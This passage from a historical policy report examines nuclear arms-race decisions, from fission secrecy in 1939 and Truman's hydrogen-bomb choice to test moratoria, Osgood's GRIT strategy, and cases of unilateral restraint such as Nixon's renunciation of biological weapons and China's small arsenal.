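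Szilard had trouble persuading even his friends to hold back their papers. As he later told the story, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Fermi eventually agreed to delay his papers, but Joliot published his first results in March. When Szilard's circle proposed a general agreement to withhold papers, Joliot cabled that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since the American press already knew of similar work. On 22 April his team reported that each split released three or four neutrons. Two days later Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, two chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the German War Office about a possible new explosive, and said the first country to use it would have an advantage nobody could match.

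Joliot was arguing that silence would be futile, and he was at least half right. Every nuclear physicist knew about fission by then, and several laboratories could count neutrons, so his silence would probably have delayed others by months rather than years. Silence can also reveal that there is a secret. American physicists stopped publishing most of their fission work in 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the gap in the journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

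Szilard never sought to stop everyone from building an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1939 he helped draft the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one first.

### Racing against a programme that did not exist

Roosevelt had good reason to worry about a German bomb when he gave the American one top priority in 1941. German scientists had discovered fission, and some of the world's best physicists were still in Germany. Germany also controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Yet McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that "false fear" had spurred Roosevelt's decision.

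The German army reviewed its uranium research in the winter of 1941–42 and concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who was surprised at how little money the scientists wanted. Speer later wrote that he gave up on building a bomb that autumn, after the scientists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Germany kept a few dozen scientists at work on a reactor, which never ran. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

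The army's reasoning is enough to explain the decision, though Heisenberg and some of his colleagues hinted after the war that they had not wanted to give Hitler a bomb. Germany expected the war to end before anybody could finish such a weapon, and its scientists thought they were ahead of everyone else. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded ten of these scientists, who were astonished by the news of Hiroshima.

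The United States raced to beat a German bomb programme that did not exist, and Germany chose not to race even though the American programme was real. Neither government was responding to what its rival was actually doing. Both had access to the same physics, but they chose differently because they held different beliefs about how long a bomb would take to build and how long the war would last.

The Americans might have learned sooner that Germany had no large bomb project, since there were some clues. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, checked the lists of lectures at German universities and found most of the physicists teaching in their usual places, whereas a crash programme would have moved them. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had any large project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American one, was understandably unwilling to rely on that,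 because wrongly dismissing a German bomb might lose the war, while building an unneeded American one would waste money.

### After the German threat had gone

In November 1944 an American intelligence team reached Strasbourg and found papers that showed how little progress Germany had made toward an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's scientific head, told an army officer that the United States would no longer need to use its own bomb. By Goudsmit's account, the officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

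Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory because he feared a German bomb. When he learned that Germany would not build one, he asked to leave, and he was gone by Christmas. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience. Forty years later he wrote that the others had stayed most often because they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most were not troubled by the question and left it to others to decide how to use their work.

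Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, recalled that people there had not considered leaving when Germany surrendered. Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder than in the weeks after the surrender.

Fear of Germany had brought many of the scientists into the project, but when that fear lapsed, the government had reasons beyond momentum to continue. The United States was still fighting Japan, and Groves's committee had discussed Japanese targets as early as May 1943. Groves also had the Soviet Union in mind. Rotblat remembered him saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real point of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Nobody else recorded that remark, but Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis.

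Still, some of what kept the project going had little to do with any enemy. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that the cost was nearing 2 billion dollars and that if the project failed, Congress would investigate it relentlessly. That gave officials a reason to want a working bomb whether or not the country needed one. The project would also continue unless someone decided to stop it, and when the papers from Strasbourg came in, no one in authority is known to have asked whether to slow down.

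### A committee that said no

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had expected this to take four or five years. It took four years and six weeks, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, but it still came as a great shock. Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, called for a "quantum jump" in response. He wanted an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super, in which an ordinary atomic bomb would set off the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been urging this for years.

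The commission put the question to its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and its power would have no upper limit because the builders could always add more deuterium, which was cheap. None of the eight members present was willing to recommend a high-priority effort to build it.

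They proposed giving up only the hydrogen bomb, not nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked for more fissile material, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and tests of the "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex that called for an unqualified commitment never to produce the Super. They argued that a weapon without limits might become one of genocide. They also argued that American work on the Super would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The majority therefore believed that holding back was the better move even if the rival built. They also hoped to limit "the totality of war" by example.

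Fermi and Rabi, who had argued about the 10 per cent ten years earlier, signed the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The committee's main report says that some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response, but the annex does not say what the United States should do if the Russians refused. It does say that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anybody who broke the pledge, and that the United States could retaliate with the bombs it had.

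In 1954, the lawyer for a government board questioning Oppenheimer's loyalty asked him whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him as answering that it "opposed the program". He also said the members had told the commission that their opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, a much softer position than the one they had signed.

### The replies

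In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), told President Truman that the commissioners had split three to two against the weapon. All five accepted that the Russians could probably build one about as fast as the United States could, that American instruments would detect the first Russian test, and that by 1956 the Super might add little to the area the United States could destroy. Lilienthal feared that the bomb would strengthen the public's belief that atomic weapons were a cheap answer to every security problem. Henry Smyth, who voted with him, observed that a decision to hold back is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

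Gordon Dean, in the minority with Strauss, replied that renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. Yet even they advised Truman to approach Moscow secretly about controls first, and to build the bomb only if that failed or looked hopeless.

Two weeks later, Strauss (1949) wrote more urgently in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He thought the weapon might take only two years to build and that the Russians might be well on the way. He argued that a "government of atheists" would not give it up for moral reasons, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. He also warned that if the United States later changed its mind during a crisis, the reversal could look like a sign of hostility. This is a real drawback of public restraint that the committee had not considered.

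The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the secretary of defence that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They did not explain what a Soviet Union with hydrogen bombs could do that American atomic bombs would not deter.

John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, recalled that Teller offered to bet that without a crash programme he would be a Russian prisoner of war in the United States within five years. After Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, Teller wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was not the scientist's job to determine whether the country should build one, though he had spent the autumn pushing for it.

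### "We have no choice"

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson. Acheson talked to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint. Bundy remarks that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason for hoping he would. The three men took their recommendation to the president on 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably had it from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice. We'll go ahead."

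The advisers had nodded when asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Truman's conclusion that he had "no choice" also depended on the Joint Chiefs' other claim, that the United States could not tolerate being without the weapon while the Soviet Union had one. The advisory committee had denied this, and nobody at the meeting debated it fully.

Truman had been under heavy pressure. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent him a 5,000-word brief arguing for the hydrogen bomb and hinted at trouble in Congress if he refused. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Truman's complaint that the military was "blitzing" him into it, but suggests that he probably never seriously considered refusing. Newspapers had begun to report the secret debate, and he wanted to act before the coverage forced him to.

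His order that day was fairly modest. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons. A letter to Lilienthal of the same date, now in Truman's *President's Secretary's Files*, directed the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible. The report behind the order, as quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether a study of feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". The study largely did prejudge them. Acheson had already cut a paragraph deferring the decision on development in order to win Johnson's agreement. In March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort. Five months after that, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still found it "impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible.

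Research on the hydrogen bomb was hard to stop halfway because, as the advisory committee had warned, only a full test could show whether a design worked. Anyone who set out to learn whether the bomb was possible would end up building one.

### How much would waiting have cost?

York had worked on the American bomb and became the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore. In his article, and at greater length in his book *The Advisors*, he asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and Stalin had ignored it.

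On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded Mike, the first true superbomb, with a force of 10 megatons, or 10 million tons of TNT. In the same month it tested King, a pure fission bomb of half a megaton. The Soviet test of August 1953 used some fusion, but York puts its power at a few hundred kilotons, probably less than King's. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb of the same kind as Mike until November 1955, three years after the American test.

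York then imagined two other histories. In both, the United States works on better fission bombs and on the booster but does not pursue the Super until the Soviet test of August 1953 alarms it. It then starts a crash programme, which takes about as long as the real one did after January 1950, or somewhat less because of faster computers and results from the booster tests. In the worst plausible case, the Soviet Union keeps to its real timetable. In the case York thought most probable, the Soviet Union takes two or three years longer because it doesn't have the Mike test as proof that a much better design exists.

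| | What happened | Worst plausible case | Most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the worst case, then, if the United States had waited, its three-year lead would have become anything from a two-month lead to a five-month lag. York did not think a few months either way would have mattered, since it takes years to go from a first test to a significant number of weapons. Meanwhile, the United States could have built bombs like King. By 1955 it had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 200.

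The weakest part of the argument is the American timetable. Mike depended on an idea that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had in early 1951, while Los Alamos was preparing a fusion experiment that the Soviet bomb had prompted. York assumes that somebody would have had the idea just as quickly after 1953. If it had taken two more years, generals could have taken the gap seriously, though the United States would still have had its fission stockpile.

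York's most probable case also relies on his guess that Soviet scientists learned something useful from Mike's fallout. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the Soviet bomb of 1953, wrote in his memoirs that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but that a chemist mistakenly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. If the Soviets learned nothing from the fallout, Mike could still have spurred them on by showing that something far bigger was possible, but the delay to their program without the test might have been shorter than York thought.

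Strauss had claimed that if the United States had waited for the first Soviet test, it would never have had time to catch up. York's dates make that very hard to believe. Roosevelt had been wrong about what his rival was doing, whereas Truman's advisers were right that the Soviet Union would try to build the weapon. If York is correct, they overestimated how much coming second would harm the United States.

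### Sakharov's testimony

Sakharov wrote that Stalin and the other Soviet leaders already understood the hydrogen bomb's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and in both cases would have pressed on and tried to exploit it.

Sakharov was 27 when he joined the project in 1948, and he never sat in Stalin's councils, so he was describing the mood of a regime rather than a discussion he had heard. But the dates support him, since his group was working on hydrogen bomb designs more than a year before Oppenheimer's committee met. Bundy also found no sign of hesitation in the Soviet accounts.

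This is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example, and it supports the Joint Chiefs' view that restraint would be futile. It weakens York's argument much less, because both of his imagined histories already assume that the Soviet Union ignores American restraint. York did mention a happier possibility, in which neither side had the weapon until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit it, but he gave that much less than an even chance. If Sakharov is right, the chance was close to zero. The evidence does not undermine the claim that a state with a large enough stock of other weapons could safely let its rival go first and then respond.

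Bundy accepted this on technical grounds and rejected it on political ones. He thought any president who held back would have suffered the heaviest political damage if the Soviet Union had then seemed to break through. That is probably true, but it makes "no choice" a claim about the danger to a president and his party. Secrecy had made that danger worse, because a president who could not tell the public how many bombs he had could hardly explain why it was safe to wait. The size of the American stockpile was so closely guarded that George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never knew it.

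### The proposal that nobody made

Bundy thought that Truman chose correctly between the two options before him, but that he should have had a third, which was to offer the Soviet Union a ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the methods that had detected the Soviet test of 1949 would detect a larger one. Both sides could have continued theoretical work, but neither could have secretly developed a bomb it trusted, because nobody could be sure the weapon worked without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had written down almost all of this, and there is no record that anyone asked them to elaborate.

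Oppenheimer understood their idea, but he warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much argument to reach Truman in time. The officials who prepared papers for Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal kept to their own agencies' concerns.

Stalin would probably have refused, if Sakharov read him correctly, but asking him would have lost the United States little time. If Truman had made the offer in February 1950, stopped all work on the Super and waited three months for a reply, Mike would have slipped to early 1953, still almost three years before its Soviet equivalent. The danger was that talks would drag on, as the talks on international control had, while critics at home accused the president of weakness. A deadline would have solved the first problem, if not the second.

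Truman therefore had more room to hold back than his question to his advisers suggested, most of it before the programme grew. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, saw that the first full test would end any chance of a ban, and he made his case privately to Acheson. By then the design looked sound and the project had strong political support. Acheson would not try to change the plan, and nobody asked Truman to postpone the test to seek a ban.

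## What happened when a state held back and its rivals did not?

Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, so York could only speculate about what would have happened if Truman had waited. In several other cases a nuclear power did hold back, and its rivals' behavior is on record. None of these cases matches the test case exactly, because the states involved stopped testing for a few months or years, gave up one kind of weapon while keeping others, or built a weapon but only in small numbers.

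### Halting tests and starting again

A state that stops testing nuclear weapons keeps its existing ones but has trouble developing new ones. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans went ahead with 35 explosions in the Pacific, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after six months.

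By then the three governments had agreed to negotiate a ban, and from November 1958 all three stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors. In 1959 Time reported that the US Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission objected to this mutual restraint because it held up research on compact weapons with less fallout. President Eisenhower overruled them and extended the halt. The negotiators could not agree on inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons.

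The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with almost no notice on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the largest in history (roughly 50 megatons). Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, attribute the resumption to pressure for testing on both sides, but only the Soviet Union had a large series ready. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

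In a repeated game, a cheat gains by building before the other side can respond. The Soviet Union gained little in 1961, because the United States had far more bombers and long-range missiles, and a few months of extra tests did not change that. The damage to trust lasted much longer. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, cites the memoirs of Jack Matlock, who advised President Reagan on the Soviet Union. Matlock recalled that when another Soviet leader stopped testing in 1985, officials in Washington remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again".

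Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to Soviet nuclear testing began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and was due to end on 1 January 1986 unless the United States joined in. The United States kept testing, setting off more than twenty explosions over about 19 months, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times, until February 1987. Of all the cases in this section, this one is closest in form to the test case, because the Soviet Union could see that the United States had not stopped and still held back.

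The Reagan administration had several reasons to refuse. It was still modernising its nuclear forces, whereas the Soviet Union had nearly finished. It wanted tests for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defence based partly in space. It also doubted it could detect cheating. Some officials believed Moscow had hurried through its tests before the deadline, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests". Gorbachev's letter had reached Reagan only a day before the public announcement, which made the offer look like propaganda.

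Some of this suspicion was justified. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet planning paper for the 1986 Reykjavik summit that lists ways limits on testing could hold back American space weapons. Gorbachev tried to answer the complaint about cheating in December 1985 by offering to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt. Time, which called the Soviet freeze "rather self-serving", reported that the administration began to listen. But Reagan concluded that month that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

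By late 1986 Gorbachev was under pressure from his own side to end the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing. Diplomats told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviet military claimed to be falling behind. In a secret memorandum of 8 December, available as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), five senior officials, including the defence minister, counted 23 American tests and warned the party leadership that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". They recommended resuming after the first American test of 1987, at about the old rate to keep the goodwill the halt had won. In public, Moscow said it had already made "serious sacrifices". The memorandum is better evidence than that statement because the officials were not writing for a foreign audience. They warned of future harm but described none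 from the first 16 months of the moratorium.

The halt did not persuade the United States to stop testing. Bidgood and Revill argue that it revived discussion of limits on testing, which led to six meetings of experts, a joint experiment in 1988 in which the two countries measured each other's explosions, and the ratification in 1990 of two treaties from the 1970s. In October 1991 Gorbachev announced another one-year halt. This time members of both parties in Congress responded with a bill to stop American tests, which became law a year later, and the United States has not tested since. The second halt resembled the first, but by then the Cold War was over and few Americans thought the Soviet Union was trying to trick them.

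### Osgood's scheme

A single refusal may only mean that the rival didn't believe the offer. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962; rules reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987), the American psychologist Charles Osgood built a strategy around this possibility called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. The Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn explains the reasoning behind it in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023). The sequence he describes begins when one state publicly declares that it wants to reduce tension and announces a first step. The step should be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the state that takes it.

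The state invites the rival to respond but does not say how, because a tense rival would think any specific demand excessive. It then carries out the step whether or not it gets a response, and takes more steps in different fields, such as trade, science or troop movements, until the rival can no longer dismiss them all as a trick. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be a little larger. If the rival does something warlike, the state responds just firmly enough to show that it isn't weak, and keeps further steps possible. Osgood called this an arms race in reverse.

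In the trial offer discussed earlier, A stops for one round and goes back to building if B does not join in. A loses less by taking one of GRIT's small steps than by stopping fully, so it can keep trying after several refusals. But because GRIT relies on small steps, it gives A no grounds for stopping altogether while B builds. In an earlier article on Osgood's strategy, Bidgood notes an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between enemies. A rival that behaves well when little is at stake may not do so later, since each successful round raises the stakes and the temptation to cheat.

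Supporters of GRIT usually cite President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. He pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The American and Soviet governments agreed on a hotline within ten days. By 25 July, American, Soviet and British negotiators had settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Khrushchev told the American negotiator how much he admired the speech. In the following months, each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for bombs, and moved some troops back from the front in central Europe, all without detailed negotiations or inspections.

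Kennedy had given up less than some accounts suggest. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records a pledge not to test in the atmosphere as long as no other country did, though Bunn writes that Kennedy promised to stop testing until there was a treaty. The United States had not tested in the atmosphere since November 1962 and went on testing underground. The treaty also allowed underground tests, and more than half of all American nuclear tests took place after it.

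Khrushchev also needed little persuading. American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013) quotes a letter he sent to Kennedy shortly before Christmas 1962, in which he wrote that the time had come to end tests "once and for all". The speech probably helped turn a shared wish into an agreement, which was useful given how long the talks had dragged on. But this case does not show that a unilateral step can persuade a rival that wants to keep building.

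It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers as a gift. Bundy, who was then advising Kennedy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who called the episode "the Kennedy experiment", thought it had stalled by the autumn because it was working too well. In his account, Moscow had begun making its own offers, which Washington had to match or spoil the mood, and West Germany was objecting more and more. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* argues that Etzioni overlooked further steps under President Johnson.

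The other favourite example began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use in battle rather than against an enemy's homeland) from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He said he would go ahead even if the Soviet Union did nothing. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar measures, some of which went further. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the steepest reduction in its history, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018). No treaty required the withdrawals of tactical weapons, and Russia never carried out everything Bush had asked for.

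Bush ignored some of Osgood's advice by beginning with an enormous step and attaching a list of specific requests. He could do so because he and Gorbachev already trusted each other, and both were afraid of losing control of the same weapons. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the country was breaking up. The Los Angeles Times article *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* quotes an American official who called the Soviet nuclear shells "a potential disaster waiting to happen". Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow was worried about its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. A Soviet official also estimated that the cuts would save 11 billion roubles.

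Each side therefore had good reason to withdraw these weapons whatever the other did, which makes this a game of harmony, whereas Osgood designed his scheme for bitter enemies. Gorbachev's long halt to nuclear testing is a better trial of Osgood's advice to persist without a response, whether or not Gorbachev had it in mind. The political scientist Alan Collins thinks Gorbachev's persistence gradually wore down Western distrust. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) concludes from Collins's account that leaders caught in such a dilemma "have real options". If Collins is right, the halt took years to have an effect, and it improved relations rather than bringing about matching restraint.

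### Giving up a weapon while the rival expands

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, because such weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He did not make the decision conditional on a Soviet response, and his officials do not appear to have consulted Moscow first. In 1971 the army began to destroy its stocks and convert its factories. The United States invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site.

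In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. It set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which worked on weapons behind the front of a civilian drug industry. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

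Nixon's decision changed Soviet diplomacy. Moscow had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 it accepted a separate biological one. The decision did not restrain the Soviet military programme, however, and may have encouraged it. Soviet biologists had told their leaders that genetic engineering would allow better weapons, and the armed forces assumed that the Americans were still working in secret. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview in which the head of a Russian research institute said that no American proof would have convinced the Soviet military otherwise. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that American double agents had made matters worse by passing Moscow false reports of a secret programme.

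The United States gave up biological weapons for good, without knowing that the Soviet Union, its main rival, was building them. If restraint always led to displacement, the Soviet Union should have gained something from two decades as the only superpower with an offensive biological programme, but it is hard to find anything it gained. A biological attack on the United States would have risked nuclear retaliation, which Soviet biologists could do nothing to prevent, and the one known disaster the programme caused happened in a Soviet city.

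Nixon's advisers had expected much the same. The President's Science Advisory Committee reported that biological weapons acted slowly, spoiled in storage and were unpredictable in the field. The National Security Council judged their value for retaliation "not great". The United States also kept its chemical weapons. The US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* says their purpose was to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

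### China's small arsenal

China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but for about half a century it declined to compete in the number of warheads. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. China had a few hundred at most, and into the 2000s it had only around twenty missiles that could reach all of the continental United States. It also promised never to use nuclear weapons first.

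Poverty and technical difficulties explain part of this, especially in the early years. In "China's Search for Assured Retaliation" (2010), the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros give more weight to what Chinese leaders believed. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping thought nuclear weapons were useful only to deter attack and blackmail, and that a small number would do. The timing favours this explanation, because China could have afforded a much larger force by the late 1990s but its arsenal grew slowly for another twenty years.

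China kept its nuclear force small, and this left it exposed. In 1969, after fighting on the border, Soviet officials hinted at an attack on Chinese nuclear sites when China had few weapons that could reach Moscow. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China became a great power with a fraction of its rivals' warheads. Its example had no visible effect on the superpowers, which built up and later cut their arsenals with each other in mind.

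China's restraint then faded. In 2021 analysts found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images of northern China. The US Defense Department estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and above 600 by 2024, and expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. A common explanation is that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons made Beijing doubt that enough of its missiles would survive a first strike. Others see a wider ambition, such as keeping the United States out of a war over Taiwan. If the first explanation is right, a small arsenal was enough only while China's rivals lacked the means to destroy it. A state that stops building when it thinks it has enough must keep watching what its rivals can do, and may have to start again.

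### Countries that gave up the bomb

South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it had made and fully controlled. It built six and began dismantling them in 1990. President F. W. de Klerk's government had feared Soviet-backed forces in Angola, but Cuba had agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops and the Soviet Union was pulling back. South Africa also wanted to end its isolation, and some observers suspect that its white leaders did not want a black government to inherit the weapons. Because the threat had largely vanished, the case offers little evidence about whether a state can hold back while it still faces one.

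Sweden worked on a bomb after 1945 and could probably have built one by the mid-1960s, with the Soviet Union just across the Baltic. It gave up the option in 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A bomb would have taken money from the air force and split the governing Social Democrats. Sweden was officially neutral, but its planners expected American help if the Soviet Union attacked.

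Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and the last of them left for Russia in 1996. In return it received money and fuel for its power stations, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 to respect its borders. John Mearsheimer, whose theory of great powers is described earlier in this report, argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

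Ukraine's nuclear disarmament is the strongest case for the view that a state that disarms beside an armed rival will suffer for it. The case is weaker than it looks because Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to take control of the weapons while Russia and the United States both pressed it to give them up. Nobody can know whether it would have succeeded or what Russia would have done in the meantime. But Ukraine had no ally bound to defend it and still faced a threat, so the usual explanations of why restraint did other states little harm do not apply to it.

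### Did states hold back only where it cost little?

The table leaves out the three countries above and compares the cases in which a nuclear power limited itself while keeping other nuclear weapons.

| What the state held back from | What the rival did | How long restraint lasted | Cost to the state | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union: nuclear tests, 1958 | US tested 35 times in the Pacific | 6 months | small, as it had just finished a series | US finished its series, but had agreed to test-ban talks before the halt ended |
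| United States: nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Soviet Union also stopped, then resumed first | almost 3 years | slower weapons research, and months of delay in answering the Soviet tests | none that lasted |
| United States: tests in the atmosphere, 1963 | did the same and signed a treaty | still in force | small, as underground tests continued | helped a willing rival to agree |
| Soviet Union: nuclear tests, 1985–87 | US tested more than 20 times | about 19 months | disputed in Moscow | no halt, but more talks and less distrust |
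| United States: biological weapons, 1969 | Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | still in force | no visible military loss | it signed a treaty and broke it |
| China: a large nuclear arsenal, from 1964 | US and Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads | about 50 years | exposure to Soviet threats in 1969 | none visible |
| United States: most tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Soviet Union announced similar cuts | no treaty, but most US cuts have lasted | some worry among officials about allies, and money saved | quick response from a willing rival |

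A sceptic can point out that most of the states in the table gave up little by holding back. None gave up a weapon that its leaders thought their survival depended on. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 and in 1985, when it had the least need to test. Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought little of, and Bush gave up weapons that modern conventional ones could largely replace. Bidgood and Revill also conclude from their three cases that unilateral steps may be more viable when weapons development has levelled off. On this reading, leaders took credit for giving up what they didn't need and never chose restraint over advantage.

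Officials at the time seldom agreed on which weapons they needed. In 1959 the Defense Department thought the United States was giving up a lot by halting nuclear tests, and Eisenhower disagreed. By 1969 the US Army had carried out large trials of biological weapons at sea and on land, and believed it had worked out how to use them in large-scale attacks. In 1991 a study for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended scrapping nuclear artillery as trouble-prone and largely obsolete. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the Pentagon's policy staff under Paul Wolfowitz strongly opposed scrapping it. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and his staff thought tactical weapons based abroad were essential to reassure allies. If Eisenhower, Nixon or Bush had listened to these officials, historians could now cite the same weapons as ones no great power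 could give up.

This reply shows that the loss from restraint was an estimate, and that presidents had some freedom over whose estimate to accept. Truman accepted a high one when he decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. The reply does not show that leaders will accept a heavy loss for the sake of restraint. The sceptic also needs a measure of the loss that does not depend on what the state did. Otherwise, anything a state gave up would count as a small loss just because the state gave it up, the same circularity that Drago complained about with "decisive" advantages. Secret assessments made before the decision are the best available measure. The science committee's report of 1969 and the Soviet memorandum of 1986 both support the sceptic, since Nixon's advisers expected to lose little, and Gorbachev's recommended testing again once they expected to lose more.

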